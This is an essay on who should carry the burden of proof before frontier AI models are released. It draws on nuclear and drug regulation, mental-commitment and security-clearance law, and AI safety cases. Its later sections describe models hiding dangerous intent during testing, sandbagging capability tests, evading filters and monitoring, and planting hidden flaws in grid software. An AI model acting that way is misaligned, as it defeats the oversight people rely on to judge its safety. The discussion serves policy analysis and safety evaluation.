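Nuclear regulators express acceptable risk in numbers. Wasil and colleagues report that applicants must show that a reactor design has an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. Nobody can run a reactor for that long to check, so engineers calculate the figure from how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail and how those failures could combine. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also wants the risk of death from reactor accidents to stay below 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans already face. The regulator decides how much danger is acceptable, and the applicant has to show that the reactor doesn't exceed it.

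A frontier model has no separate parts with known failure rates, so its developer cannot do the same calculation. Drug trials are a closer comparison, because researchers can test a drug without fully understanding how it works. *An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, concludes that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly. The product is hard to define, since developers keep updating a model and other companies build on it, and responsibility is spread among all of them. The possible harms are too uncertain for anyone to give them reliable probabilities, and they may spread from one place to another. Carpenter and Ezell still thought that better testing methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems.

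*From Transparency to Justification* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2022) would apply the burden to many more systems. It proposes "unlawfulness by default", under which some developers could not deploy an AI system until they had shown that it was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. Malgieri and Pasquale's later article gives an example. Researchers found that people who searched Bing for information about Parkinson's disease tended to move their mouse with slight tremors that only a machine could detect. A regulator could license health care providers to use these tremors for early diagnosis but refuse companies that wanted to discriminate against the people identified. The applicant would have to justify a particular use of the system as well as the system itself.

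Malgieri and Pasquale also have a reason for deciding before release that does not depend on catastrophe. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority acted against the companion chatbot Replika and then ChatGPT, after many people had come to rely on them. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right, but they report that many users suffered emotional distress, so regulators risked doing harm whether they acted or not. Their proposal is easier to carry out than a rule about dangerous intent would be, because testers can measure accuracy and many kinds of discrimination but have no comparable way to measure a disposition that a model may be hiding.

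### Whether the rule amounts to a ban

One reader of Wasil's post replied that anyone who wants to ban AI development should say so. The reader argued that nobody knows what a proof of safety would look like, so a rule that required proof beyond reasonable doubt would stop all development if officials enforced it literally. If they enforced it less strictly, companies might submit six-thousand-page documents that only a large compliance department could write, or prove something narrow that has little to do with safety, such as that a model never outputs a racial slur.

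Another reader preferred the phrase "burden of evidence", because a company could realistically report only that it had spent a certain amount on testing and found no problems. But a duty to report that is only a burden of production. It would bring back the rule Wasil objected to, with the company's own staff doing the testing.

The objection is strong for frontier models under a very strict standard. Wasil admitted in 2023 that researchers had no concrete answer to what evidence would be enough, and according to Cotra they were still far from one in 2026. But the rule need not stop all AI development. It could apply only to systems that might do serious harm, and hold those back only until the evidence improved, as drug law does with every new drug. A developer who asked to do less, such as release a model to a few users with its riskiest functions removed, would also have less to prove.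 For the most dangerous systems, the rule might amount to a ban for years. Its supporters should admit this and argue that wrongful release is bad enough to justify the wait.

A related complaint is that nobody can prove a negative. The deep learning researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Reason, argues that the creator of a general-purpose model cannot ensure that nobody ever uses it to do harm, any more than the developer of a word processor could. This is a strong objection to requiring proof that harm will never happen, but drug and reactor companies do not have to prove that. They support more limited claims, such as that a reactor will not suffer core damage more than once in 10,000 years on average. Such claims are harder to support for AI in practice, because a model might behave well only during tests, while a pump works the same whether or not an engineer is watching. A long record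 of good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence for a model than for a pump.

### Competition, races and overcautious regulators

Meeting a burden of proof costs money, and large companies can afford it more easily. NTIA thought it impractical to certify every AI system. It also noted a concern that licensing would help incumbents, citing a comment from Engine, a start-up advocacy group, that licensing would create a "regulatory moat." OpenAI, itself an incumbent, told NTIA that it supported licensing for future generations of the most capable models.

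Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two American critics of AI regulation, make a similar point in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*. They expect a special AI regulator to end up serving the industry, because companies that help write the first rules would benefit from raising their rivals' costs.

Malgieri and Pasquale reply that the duty could start with the largest companies, for example once a system affects more than a million people. They admit that company size is an imperfect guide, because a small start-up could sell a risky system for scoring students. For frontier models, a capability threshold would match the danger better. It would also spare most small companies, since few can afford to train such a model.

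Another reader of Wasil's post worried that strict rules would let a less responsible company deploy artificial general intelligence before a responsible one could. If a national rule bound every developer in the country, only foreign rivals would escape it, though Thierer and Chilson expect some developers to move abroad if the process becomes a bureaucratic nightmare. But if the rule applied to sales, as it does for drugs, a company that moved would still have to comply to sell in the country it left. The rule would not affect a foreign developer that sells only elsewhere, and it would not stop a company from using a dangerous model internally unless it also covered training and internal use.

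Some people who agreed with Wasil doubted that the FDA was a good model. One said that it had kept comparatively safe and highly effective medicines from patients, and preferred aviation regulators, who have a better reputation. Another answered that aviation regulators have an easier job because too much caution about aircraft mostly costs money. Patients can die when a medicine is held back, so critics attack the FDA both for being slow and for being lax. This participant expected an AI regulator to be in the FDA's position. If so, making objectors carry the burden would not end the complaints, but more of them would come from people harmed by bad releases.

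Governments may also block releases without any formal rule. In 2026 the White House used export controls against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic shut them down for weeks. That July the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed, argued that this informal process was in some ways worse. Nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. In the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, Thierer and Chilson warned that unexplained interventions would make companies delay new models. If governments published a burden of proof, companies would at least know what they had to show.

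### Permissionless innovation

Thierer also argues that developers should not need permission at all. He supports "permissionless innovation", meaning that people may try new technologies unless someone shows a good reason to stop them. The main alternative is the precautionary principle, which allows regulators to act against a possible harm before science has fully established it. In Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), Thierer complains that the precautionary principle treats innovation as "guilty until proven innocent". According to the summary of his study for the R Street Institute, people generally reject such a standard as unfair to individuals, and the more permissive approach helped make American technology companies successful.

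The comparison with criminal trials does not help him much, because refusing a product punishes nobody. His better argument is that people can deal with problems as they arise instead of guessing about them beforehand. Agencies such as the FDA can already recall unsafe products. This approach works well for correctable faults that appear gradually. It does not work if a model's first serious failure is irreversible, or if thousands of people have already downloaded copies.

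In an interview with the Manhattan Institute, Thierer said that governments should leave innovators alone unless critics have a compelling case that a technology would do serious harm, and he gave a drug with dangerous side effects as an example. Critics therefore carry the first burden, but they can meet it. The example is awkward for him because Congress decided that new drugs as a group were risky enough for every manufacturer to have to prove its own product safe, so the FDA does not wait for evidence that a particular drug is dangerous. Wasil wants governments to make the same decision about frontier AI. He and Thierer disagree about whether the case against frontier AI is already compelling, and about whether critics must make it again for each model.

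Free speech is a further problem in the United States. Thierer and Chilson suggest that if code counts as speech then algorithms do too, so mandatory audits could lead to political interference with what people say. Malgieri and Pasquale answer that American law already forbids lenders to use race, sex or religion in credit scoring, a restriction they consider vital to a fair credit system. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that a general approval system would be constitutional, partly because its procedures would protect developers who felt wronged.

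### A burden that shifts or grows

Lawmakers can also choose a position between these two. The table shows what would happen to a frontier model under each of the main options if outside testers found nothing wrong with it.

| Rule | What happens to the model |
|---|---|
| Testers must find danger | It is free to go out |
| Developer must produce test results | It can go out once the developer has filed them |
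| Burden shifts after a warning sign | It can go out, because no sign has appeared |
| Burden grows with capability | It stays back if it is above a set level of capability, until the developer proves it safe |
| Developer must always prove safety | It stays back until the developer proves it safe |

American patent law sometimes shifts the burden of proof to the accused. Suppose a company has patented a way of making a product and suspects that a rival is secretly using it. If the company shows that this is substantially likely and that it made a reasonable effort to find out, the rival must prove that it used another method. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* proposes a similar rule for AI training. Under the normal federal rule on presumptions, the developer would only have to produce evidence that its model had a clean history, but the paper would make the developer prove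 it on the balance of probabilities.

A safety regulator could shift the burden of proof to the developer after a warning sign, such as testers catching a model lying about its actions or trying to switch off its monitoring. The developer would then have to prove that it had found and removed the cause. This would partly answer Thierer's objection to acting on hypothetical problems, and it would place little burden on developers whose systems never raised concern. But it would not answer Wasil's objection, because the most dangerous model might give no warning. It would also give companies a reason not to look for warning signs. The rule would need to require every frontier developer to provide results from tests chosen by someone else.

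A model's capabilities can trigger the burden of proof even if the model has done nothing wrong. In early 2023, METR helped devise what *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* calls frontier safety policies. In such a policy, a company names the dangerous capabilities it is not yet prepared to handle safely and commits to stronger protections if a model acquires them. Capability is a sensible trigger because a more capable model could do more harm if it had dangerous intent, which raises the error-cost ratio and lowers the approval threshold.

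On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, called the proposals a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His suspicion is reasonable if the company that has to demonstrate its safeguards also decides whether they are sufficient. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have government agencies decide. They would publish a scale of AI hazard levels and the safeguards required at each level, as they already do for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

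OpenAI has been more cautious about how much developers can currently prove. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, it stated that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough, but OpenAI describes those as a goal to work towards. In effect, it accepts a burden of production now and leaves the burden of persuasion until methods improve. That may be enough for a model of modest capability, but it would also allow a developer to keep training a model that could already cause a catastrophe after filing documents that fail to show it is safe.

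## Where people already have to show that they are not dangerous

People may hide their intentions from an examiner, which drugs and reactors cannot do. American rules about people who may be violent or disloyal are therefore a closer comparison for a model that may be hiding something. Some of these rules require the government to prove that a person is dangerous, and others require the person to remove doubt about whether they are.

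| Decision | Who carries the burden of persuasion | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Committing someone to a mental hospital in a civil case | The government | Clear and convincing evidence |
| Holding an arrested person before trial as too dangerous to release | The government | Clear and convincing evidence |
| Releasing a patient after an insanity acquittal (District of Columbia, 1983) | The patient | Balance of probabilities |
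| Granting a security clearance | In effect, the applicant | "Clearly consistent" with national security |

### Confining people who might be dangerous

In *Addington*, a mother asked a Texas court to commit her son to a mental hospital indefinitely after police arrested him for threatening to assault her. Frank Addington admitted that he was mentally ill but denied that he was probably dangerous. The U.S. Supreme Court required the state to prove both points by clear and convincing evidence. It reasoned that he should not have to share the risk of error equally with the state, because wrongly confining him would harm him far more than leaving him free would harm the state. The justices also worried that juries might commit people for a few odd acts of the kind everyone does at some time.

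The Court stopped short of the criminal standard partly because predictions are hard to prove and partly because a mistaken commitment is easier to correct than a mistaken conviction. Doctors keep observing the patient, and relatives keep asking questions. *Clear but Unconvincing*, a law review article, argues that the Court should have required proof beyond reasonable doubt and left experts and lawmakers to deal with the unreliability of psychiatric opinion. This argument is stronger if later reviews often fail to release people who should not be committed.

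In 1975, police arrested Michael Jones for trying to steal a jacket from a department store, an offence with a maximum sentence of one year. A court in the District of Columbia found him not guilty by reason of insanity and sent him to a mental hospital. To leave, he had to prove that he was no longer mentally ill or no longer dangerous. He was entitled to a hearing within 50 days and could ask for another every six months. After more than a year, he demanded that the court either release him or make the government prove its case under the ordinary commitment rules.

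In *Jones v. United States* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to reject Jones's challenge to his confinement after an insanity acquittal. The majority reasoned that the verdict had established beyond reasonable doubt that he committed a crime, and that Jones himself had argued that mental illness caused it. There was little risk of confining someone who was merely eccentric, and Congress could reasonably presume that the illness and the danger continued. This resembles a rule that shifts the burden of proof to an AI developer after a warning sign, except that Jones's warning sign was a proven crime. The Court did not decide whether the burden of proof at release hearings was constitutional, because Jones had not challenged it.

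The U.S. Supreme Court set a limit nine years later in *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992). A Louisiana court had found Terry Foucha not guilty of burglary and a firearms offence by reason of insanity. In 1988 a hospital panel reported no sign of mental illness since his arrival and recommended a conditional discharge. A doctor then testified that Foucha had recovered from a drug-induced psychosis, but that he had an antisocial personality, which the doctor did not consider a mental disease, and had been in several fights at the hospital. The doctor would not "feel comfortable in certifying" that Foucha would be harmless. Because Louisiana put the burden of proof on Foucha, the doctor's doubt was enough for the state court to return him to the hospital.

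The justices held, by five votes to four, that the state could keep him only while he was both ill and dangerous. They noted that no witness had testified that he would be a danger. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987) they had upheld a law that let judges hold some arrested people before trial as too dangerous to release, but that law covered only serious charges, strictly limited how long people could be held and made the government prove the danger. Louisiana's reasoning, they said, would also let a state keep any convict with a similar personality after his sentence ended. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote the majority needed, thought a narrower law might still allow the detention of sane but dangerous people. Three Louisiana prosecutors, Connick, Butler and Allemand (2023), later asked the Court to overrule or substantially modify *Foucha*. They objected that it stops states from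 holding people whose conduct in hospital has proved them dangerous.

### How often predictions of danger are wrong

Justice Brennan, dissenting in *Jones*, reported that even the best attempts to identify dangerous individuals had been wrong about two-thirds of the time. Almost all the mistakes were predictions of danger that never came true. His sources date from the 1970s and early 1980s, so the figure doesn't show how well current methods work. But part of the problem was arithmetic and remains today, because when few people in a group are dangerous, even a fairly good test will flag more harmless people than dangerous ones.

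Suppose a test flags 70% of dangerous people and, by mistake, 15% of harmless ones. The results depend on the base rate, meaning the share of the group that is dangerous:

| Dangerous people among 10,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3,500 | 750 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 700 | 1,350 | 66% |
| 100 | 70 | 1,485 | 95% |

Some dangerous people also pass. If 1,000 of the 10,000 are dangerous, nearly 4% of those who pass are dangerous. A careful doctor might refuse to certify anyone who passes. So Foucha's doctor may have hesitated as much because of the limits of psychiatry as because of anything about Foucha.

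Brennan thought that repeated violence made further violence more likely, and that time without another offence made it less likely. In one study, former mental patients with a single earlier arrest were slightly less likely than the general public to be arrested for a violent crime. Hardly anyone had studied whether attempted shoplifting predicted anything. The majority in *Jones* answered that when the science is uncertain, courts should defer to reasonable decisions by lawmakers. Brennan agreed that the government could act despite the uncertainty, but he objected to making Jones bear so much of the risk of error, possibly for the rest of his life.

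Nobody can count the harmless people whom such rules have kept confined, as with safe AI systems that are withheld. Individual cases are also hard to interpret. Jones got out, but the government reported that it had to recommit him as an emergency two weeks later. Foucha was still seeking release four years after the panel recommended it, but he had been in fights in the hospital, so he may not have been harmless.

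The clearest injustice is in *Jackson v. Indiana* (1972), which the justices discussed in *Foucha*. Indiana had charged a deaf man who could not speak with two robberies and committed him until he became fit to stand trial. It then emerged that no treatment could make him fit, but the state courts refused to release him. He would have stayed in an institution for life without a trial if the U.S. Supreme Court had not intervened.

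Confinement can also make it harder for a patient to get the evidence he needs. Brennan noted that long-term patients may be unable to pay for an independent medical opinion, and that drugs that keep a patient calm may not show how he would behave without them. At one of Jones's hearings, the government cited his passivity on the ward as a sign that he had not recovered. Brennan thought Jones's medication made it unlikely that he could be active in anything.

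### Security clearances

Applicants for security clearances face a heavier burden than Jones did, and judges have mostly accepted it. In 1981 Thomas Egan took a labourer's job at a base in Washington State where the US Navy refits Trident nuclear submarines. Every job there required a clearance, so while officials investigated him he did limited work and could not board a submarine.

In 1983 the Navy proposed to deny Egan a security clearance. It cited his convictions for assault and illegal gun possession, two earlier gun convictions that he had left off his application, and his past drinking problems. Egan replied that he had paid his debt to society, that he had thought the form did not cover convictions more than seven years old, and that alcohol had not been a problem for him for three years. He also sent favourable statements from his supervisors. The Navy answered that his information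 did not "sufficiently explain, mitigate, or refute" its reasons (*Thomas E. Egan, Petitioner, v. Department of the Navy, Respondent*, Federal Circuit, 1986). He lost his job because the base had no work for anyone without a clearance.

Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which upholds dismissals of federal employees only if a preponderance of the evidence supports them. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the board could not examine the Navy's reasons for refusing him a security clearance. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that nobody has a "right" to a clearance. Officials may grant one only when it is "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security", which he took to mean that they should err on the side of refusal. A board that applied the ordinary civil standard would reverse that preference, because it would have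 to side with an applicant who was 40% likely to betray secrets.

Blackmun also thought outsiders without expertise in protecting secrets could not judge how much risk was acceptable. The Justice Department's *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (1987) had made the related point that the board's mission was to protect employees, not the nation. Justice Byron White, dissenting, thought the board could defer to the Navy and still give people a hearing. Without one, an employee could lose his job over false allegations.

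White's concern has become more serious as officials have expanded their use of *Egan*. Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, explains that the case began as a dispute about what Congress had intended, but officials now often cite it to claim broad, even unchecked, presidential power over national security. In 2018 President Trump announced that he had revoked the clearance of a former CIA director who had criticised him.

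The current rules for US security clearances are in the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). They cover thirteen subjects, including allegiance, foreign contacts, debts, alcohol and the handling of protected information. Officials must resolve "any doubt" in favour of national security. The Energy Department's version, *Application of the National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* in the Code of Federal Regulations, had the same rule in February 2026. Applicants lose if doubt remains, so in practice they carry the burden of persuasion.

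Under the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992), the government still normally has to give a contractor's employee specific reasons and a chance to reply before it finally refuses him a clearance. He can have a lawyer, ask for a hearing and cross-examine most of the people who gave information against him. If he will not answer relevant questions, officials can stop processing his case.

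Nobody could get a security clearance if officials took "any doubt" literally. In practice, they weigh the good and bad in a person's whole life, including how serious an incident was, how long ago it happened and whether it is likely to happen again. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (2006) cleared an applicant who had broken company policy by opening an inappropriate email that caused problems with his co-workers' computers. Officials can also approve someone with a warning, or with measures to manage a particular risk. The doubt rule makes officials cautious without giving them a threshold. A rule for AI that copied the phrase would leave regulators to choose a threshold case by case, without telling developers what it was.

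The guidelines state that there is "no positive test for allegiance", so officials look for warning signs, such as support for sabotage or espionage. They may not refuse anyone solely because of a polygraph's technical readings. They rely heavily on applicants' honesty, so they treat a deliberate lie as a serious concern in itself.

After approval, a system called continuous vetting keeps checking people and alerts officials to new information. Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reports that contractors have urged the responsible agency to publish more data on how it handles these alerts. Without such data, outsiders cannot tell how many alerts concern harmless people.

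### Why refusing a privilege needs less proof

Committing someone to a hospital takes away a freedom he already has, whereas refusing him a clearance keeps him from government secrets but leaves him free to live where he likes and work elsewhere. Blackmun stressed that a refusal is not a judgment on character, since officials may refuse someone merely because he has close relatives in a hostile country. A wrongful refusal therefore usually does less harm than a wrongful commitment, so for the same danger the error-cost ratio is higher for clearances.

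The formula captures only part of the difference, because people have a right to freedom from physical restraint but no similar right to read secret documents. The justices in *Foucha* treated that freedom as a fundamental right, which a state cannot override just because the public would be slightly safer on balance.

The line between a privilege and a liberty is less clear when someone's living depends on the privilege. White quoted an earlier case about a contractor's employee who risked losing his chosen profession, and Egan did lose his job. Losses like these are a good reason to give applicants a hearing and written reasons, but a weaker reason to give them the benefit of the doubt, because a hearing can correct false allegations without lowering the standard.

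### Clearing a person and clearing a model

Deciding to release an AI model is more like granting a clearance than convicting a defendant, because release and clearance both depend on a prediction. No positive test can show that a model lacks dangerous intent. If no expert will certify that a powerful model is harmless, a regulator can reasonably block its release, although a similar refusal by experts could not justify confining Foucha. The regulator will also block some safe models, and nobody can say how many because the base rate of dangerous intent among frontier models is unknown.

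*Egan* gives less support to a developer that wants to approve its own model. The Court deferred to the Navy because the Navy was responsible for protecting the secrets, whereas such a developer is closer to an applicant who grants himself a clearance.

Investigators can check decades of an applicant's life with employers, courts and banks that had no part in the application. A new model has no such history, and its developer produced most of its records. But testers can put a model in the same situation thousands of times and examine its internal workings, which no investigator can do with a person. These advantages are less useful if the model behaves differently outside the tests.

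Brennan's point about medicated patients also applies to AI models. A model's good behavior while filters block its worst outputs does not show what it would do without them. Jones could not easily produce better evidence from inside a hospital, which made his burden unfair. A developer can remove the filters and retest the model in a secure setting, so expecting the developer to provide the evidence is fairer.

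Clearance officials can also rely on what applicants stand to lose. Applicants who lie on the form risk their careers, and those who later betray secrets risk prison. A model has no career or family to protect, and a model with dangerous intent has every reason to hide it during testing. The penalties for dishonesty have to fall on the developer, which cannot disclose an intention it has not discovered.

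The guidelines call for a "common sense judgment", and officials can make one because they have a lot in common with the applicant. They understand how debts or a threatened relative might lead someone to betray a secret. Officials have no comparable experience of what might lead a model to do harm, so their common sense could make them too trusting or too suspicious.

A security clearance covers one person, whereas a company may run thousands of copies of a model. Suppose one cleared employee in 1,000 is disloyal. An agency with 1,000 employees can then expect to have about one disloyal employee, whose loyal colleagues may notice and report the problem. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of dangerous intent and a company runs 1,000 copies of it, the average number of dangerous workers is the same. But the company will have either none or 1,000, and in the second case there are no loyal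 copies to report the others. A level of doubt that an agency can accept about each employee may therefore be far too high for a model.

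## Stating the claim and building the safety case

A regulator can't tell whether a developer has met its burden of proof until the developer states exactly what it is trying to prove. "The model is safe" is too vague, because a model might be safe for summarising medical papers but unsafe for prescribing drugs, and an update could make a safe model unsafe. Nearly every useful system also carries some risk, so the developer has to say how much risk it counts as safe.

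To make a safety claim that others can judge, a developer has to specify the harm, the use, the period and the acceptable risk. For example, a developer might claim that if hospitals use its model for the next year to summarise patients' records, the chance that a mistake by the model will kill someone is less than 1 in 10,000. A critic could then ask whether the developer tested the model on real hospital records, or whether it has changed the model since those tests.

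### Acceptable risk in numbers

*Affirmative safety* gives examples of the limits that regulators might set:

| Catastrophe | Example of an acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Unprecedented concentration of power, or an unexpected economic shock | 1 in 1,000 |
| Widespread discrimination, or misinformation that seriously threatens democracy or national security | 1 in 10,000 |
| Biological weapons, major cyberattacks, other major threats to national security, or widespread loss of control | 1 in 100,000 |

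Loss of control here means that AI systems escape human control, which might lead to human extinction. The paper offers its figures only as illustrations, not as a substitute for a proper process for setting limits. They are not based on a calculation of the harm from each kind of error. If they were, the limit for loss of control would probably be much lower than the limit for a major cyberattack, because extinction is so much worse.

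The figures also have no time period. A limit of 1 in 100,000 could apply to each model or to everything a developer does in a year. Suppose ten developers each release ten models a year. If each model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a loss of control, the total chance is about 1 in 1,000 per year, or 1% over ten years. If the limit covers all of a developer's models for the year, the total over ten years is 0.1%.

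Engineers of electronic safety systems avoid this problem by using yearly rates. *Affirmative safety* reports that the International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for such systems, calls a failure "frequent" if its yearly chance is above 1 in 1,000, "occasional" if it is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and "incredible" if it is below 1 in 10 million. If the paper's limit for loss of control is a yearly rate, it is at the bottom of the "occasional" range.

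A limit on harm is different from an approval threshold, which is the highest acceptable probability that the system is dangerous. To convert one into the other, the developer has to estimate how likely a dangerous system is to cause the harm. Suppose the limit for loss of control is 1 in 100,000 per year, and only a model with dangerous intent could cause it. If such a model had a 1% chance per year of causing it, the probability of dangerous intent would have to be below 1 in 1,000. If the chance were 50%, the probability of dangerous intent would have to be below 1 in 50,000. The developer of a more capable model therefore needs stronger evidence about its intent to meet the same limit.

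### Inability, safeguards and intent

The simplest way to show that a risk is low is to show that the model cannot cause the harm. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) use this approach to sketch a safety case for a current model. They call it an inability argument, following Clymer and colleagues (2024). Experts decide which capabilities a model would need to cause a catastrophe, and the developer shows that its model lacks them. The argument is attractive because a model's intentions hardly matter if it lacks the ability to cause the harm.

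An inability claim does not last, however, because users find better ways to prompt a finished model, connect it to new tools or train it further. The sketch therefore leaves a margin for a year of expected improvements in prompting and tools, and for some extra training. Once improvements use up that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

New models can also be too capable for a developer to argue that they are safe because they lack dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, so Anthropic cannot make that argument for those weapons. Anthropic still makes it for novel weapons, because the model's weaknesses limit how well it can replace scarce human experts.

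A developer can instead claim that restrictions outside the model, such as filters and monitoring, would prevent the harm, but this claim becomes harder to defend as models get better at evading them. Otherwise, the developer must claim that the model would not cause a catastrophe even if it could, which requires showing, among other things, that it has no dangerous intent.

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the argument changes with capability. Anthropic would consider serious sabotage very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people checked everything they did. It would consider sabotage highly plausible if models routinely did important technical work with very little supervision, as senior employees do. The likelihood would then depend partly on whether the models had dangerous goals.

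At that time, Anthropic still based its case for Claude Opus 4.6 in part on the model's limited ability in long software tasks. Nine months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that its newest models had helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. A developer could hardly use the February argument for those models.

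Even when a model is unable to do harm, proving it may depend on the model's intent. Testers measure ability by giving the model difficult tasks. A model could fail these tasks deliberately so that it seems harmless, which researchers call sandbagging. For a model that could sandbag convincingly, a low score would be good evidence of inability only if the developer had some other reason to think the model was trying.

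Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities. Developers will therefore most need the claim about intent for the models whose safety is hardest to establish.

### The parts of a safety case

A developer can defend any of these claims in a safety case, a structured argument that covers a stated use in stated conditions. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

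Companies in industries such as energy and transport traditionally showed that their equipment was safe by following set design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not encourage companies to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. A safety case instead requires the company to explain why its own system is safe. The method has since spread to defence, aerospace, healthcare and high-rise buildings, although some engineers think it gives false assurance.

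A safety case may suit AI because a rule about how to design or test a model could soon be out of date. Developers can change their methods as the technology changes, as long as they can still explain why the result is safe.

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. Their sketch, which they do not claim would be good enough for a real model, shows what each might contain:

| Part | What it has to provide | Example from the sketch |
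|---|---|---|
| Objectives | What "safe enough" means | A chance below 1 in 10 million per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people |
| Arguments | Reasons to conclude that the system meets the objectives | The model lacks the capabilities it would need to cause such an event |
| Evidence | Support for each step of the argument | Capability tests, consultations with experts and reports from outside testers |
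| Scope | The system, its use and the conditions under which the argument holds | Anyone with a free online account can use the model, and the developer must write a new case after a set amount of improvement |

The developer carries the burden of persuasion, because the reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe and changes that view only if the arguments are convincing. Test results alone would meet only a burden of production, so the developer must also explain why they are relevant and sufficient. It also isn't enough for the developer to show that it followed its own safety policy. If the policy allows the release of any model below a certain capability level, the case must explain why such models are safe enough.

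The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be that the system meets the objectives, which set the acceptable level of risk. Buhl and colleagues want developers to state their confidence in each claim and in the conclusion. This matters a great deal when the objective is strict. Suppose the limit is a risk of 1 in 10 million per year, and a regulator is 95% sure that the argument that the system meets it is sound. If the regulator thinks the risk would be 1 in 1,000 per year should the argument be wrong, the 5% doubt adds a risk of 1 in 20,000 per year, which is 500 times the limit. Nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so making the 1 in 10 million figure more precise would achieve very little.

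### A case that a model has no dangerous intent

Suppose a developer wants to sell electricity companies a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software by itself, to maintain the programs that control their power grids. An agent with dangerous intent could plant a hidden flaw and use it later to cause a blackout. The regulator has judged that wrongly releasing the agent would be 99 times as bad as wrongly withholding it, so the approval threshold is 1%.

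The developer's top claim is that, if electricity companies use this version of the agent to maintain grid software for the next twelve months, the probability that it has dangerous intent at any time in that period is below 1%. Four sub-claims support it:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training was unlikely to give the agent dangerous intent. | Training records, a search for tasks that rewarded cheating or deception, and a log of everyone who changed the training data | Researchers know what kinds of training produce dangerous intent. |
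| 2. The agent does not act as though it had dangerous intent. | Thousands of simulated jobs in which it could plant a flaw and apparently escape notice, and a review of all its code from a six-month trial | The agent would behave in the same way if it did not suspect a test. |
| 3. The agent's internal workings show no sign of dangerous intent. | An examination with tools that have already identified deceptive models in a blind trial | Tools that detect intent planted by researchers also detect intent that arises by accident. |
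| 4. The agent will not acquire dangerous intent during the year. | A check that customers receive exactly the version tested, a ban on further training, and simulations of year-long use | Customers' instructions and the agent's own notes will not change its disposition in ways the simulations missed. |

The first three sub-claims use evidence about a model's training, outputs and internal workings, which *Affirmative safety* calls developmental, behavioural and cognitive evidence. The blind trial is based on a proposal in the same paper. Researchers would train some models to follow instructions honestly and others to disobey when they seemed to be unobserved. The examiners would see only situations in which both kinds of model gave identical answers, so they would have to identify the deceptive models from their internal workings. They would not know how many of the models, perhaps 100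 in total, were deceptive.

The argument begins with the training records because the finished agent cannot change how it behaved or what it learned during training. If the records give little reason to expect dangerous intent, the regulator starts with modest doubt. The simulated jobs then reduce that doubt, unless the agent was hiding its intent, which the examination of its internal workings is meant to detect. The fourth sub-claim extends the conclusion from the day of the tests to the rest of the year.

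The whole case can fail at that last step. If the regulator thinks there is a 2% chance that the agent will acquire dangerous intent during the year, the top claim fails even if the agent is certainly harmless today. The developer could shorten the period to three months, or delete the agent's notes after every job and test it again without them.

The first three sub-claims support one another in a different way. The safety case can still hold despite an error in the training records if the other evidence is strong enough. But if one problem affects all three sub-claims, their agreement is much weaker evidence. For example, an earlier model with dangerous intent might have written some of the training data, graded the simulated jobs and helped build the tools for examining the agent. All three kinds of evidence would then depend on trusting that model.

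The third assumption is probably the weakest. In 2024, *Affirmative safety* found no discovery about a model's internal workings that meaningfully strengthened an argument for the model's safety. Anthropic's February case did include research on a model's internal workings, under the heading "exploratory interpretability investigations". Even a perfect score in a blind trial would not show whether intent that arises by accident looks the same inside a model as intent that researchers put there. The regulator might therefore reject the developer's case, but the developer would at least know which assumption needed more evidence.

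The case covers only intent. An agent with no harmful intent could still cause a blackout by mistake, or because a criminal gave it false instructions. The developer would need separate arguments for those risks before claiming the agent was safe to use on a power grid.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes an argument of this general kind. The trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded in October 2025 that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would, through their own actions, contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The February 2026 edition gave almost the same rating. The company raised the rating to "low" in August.

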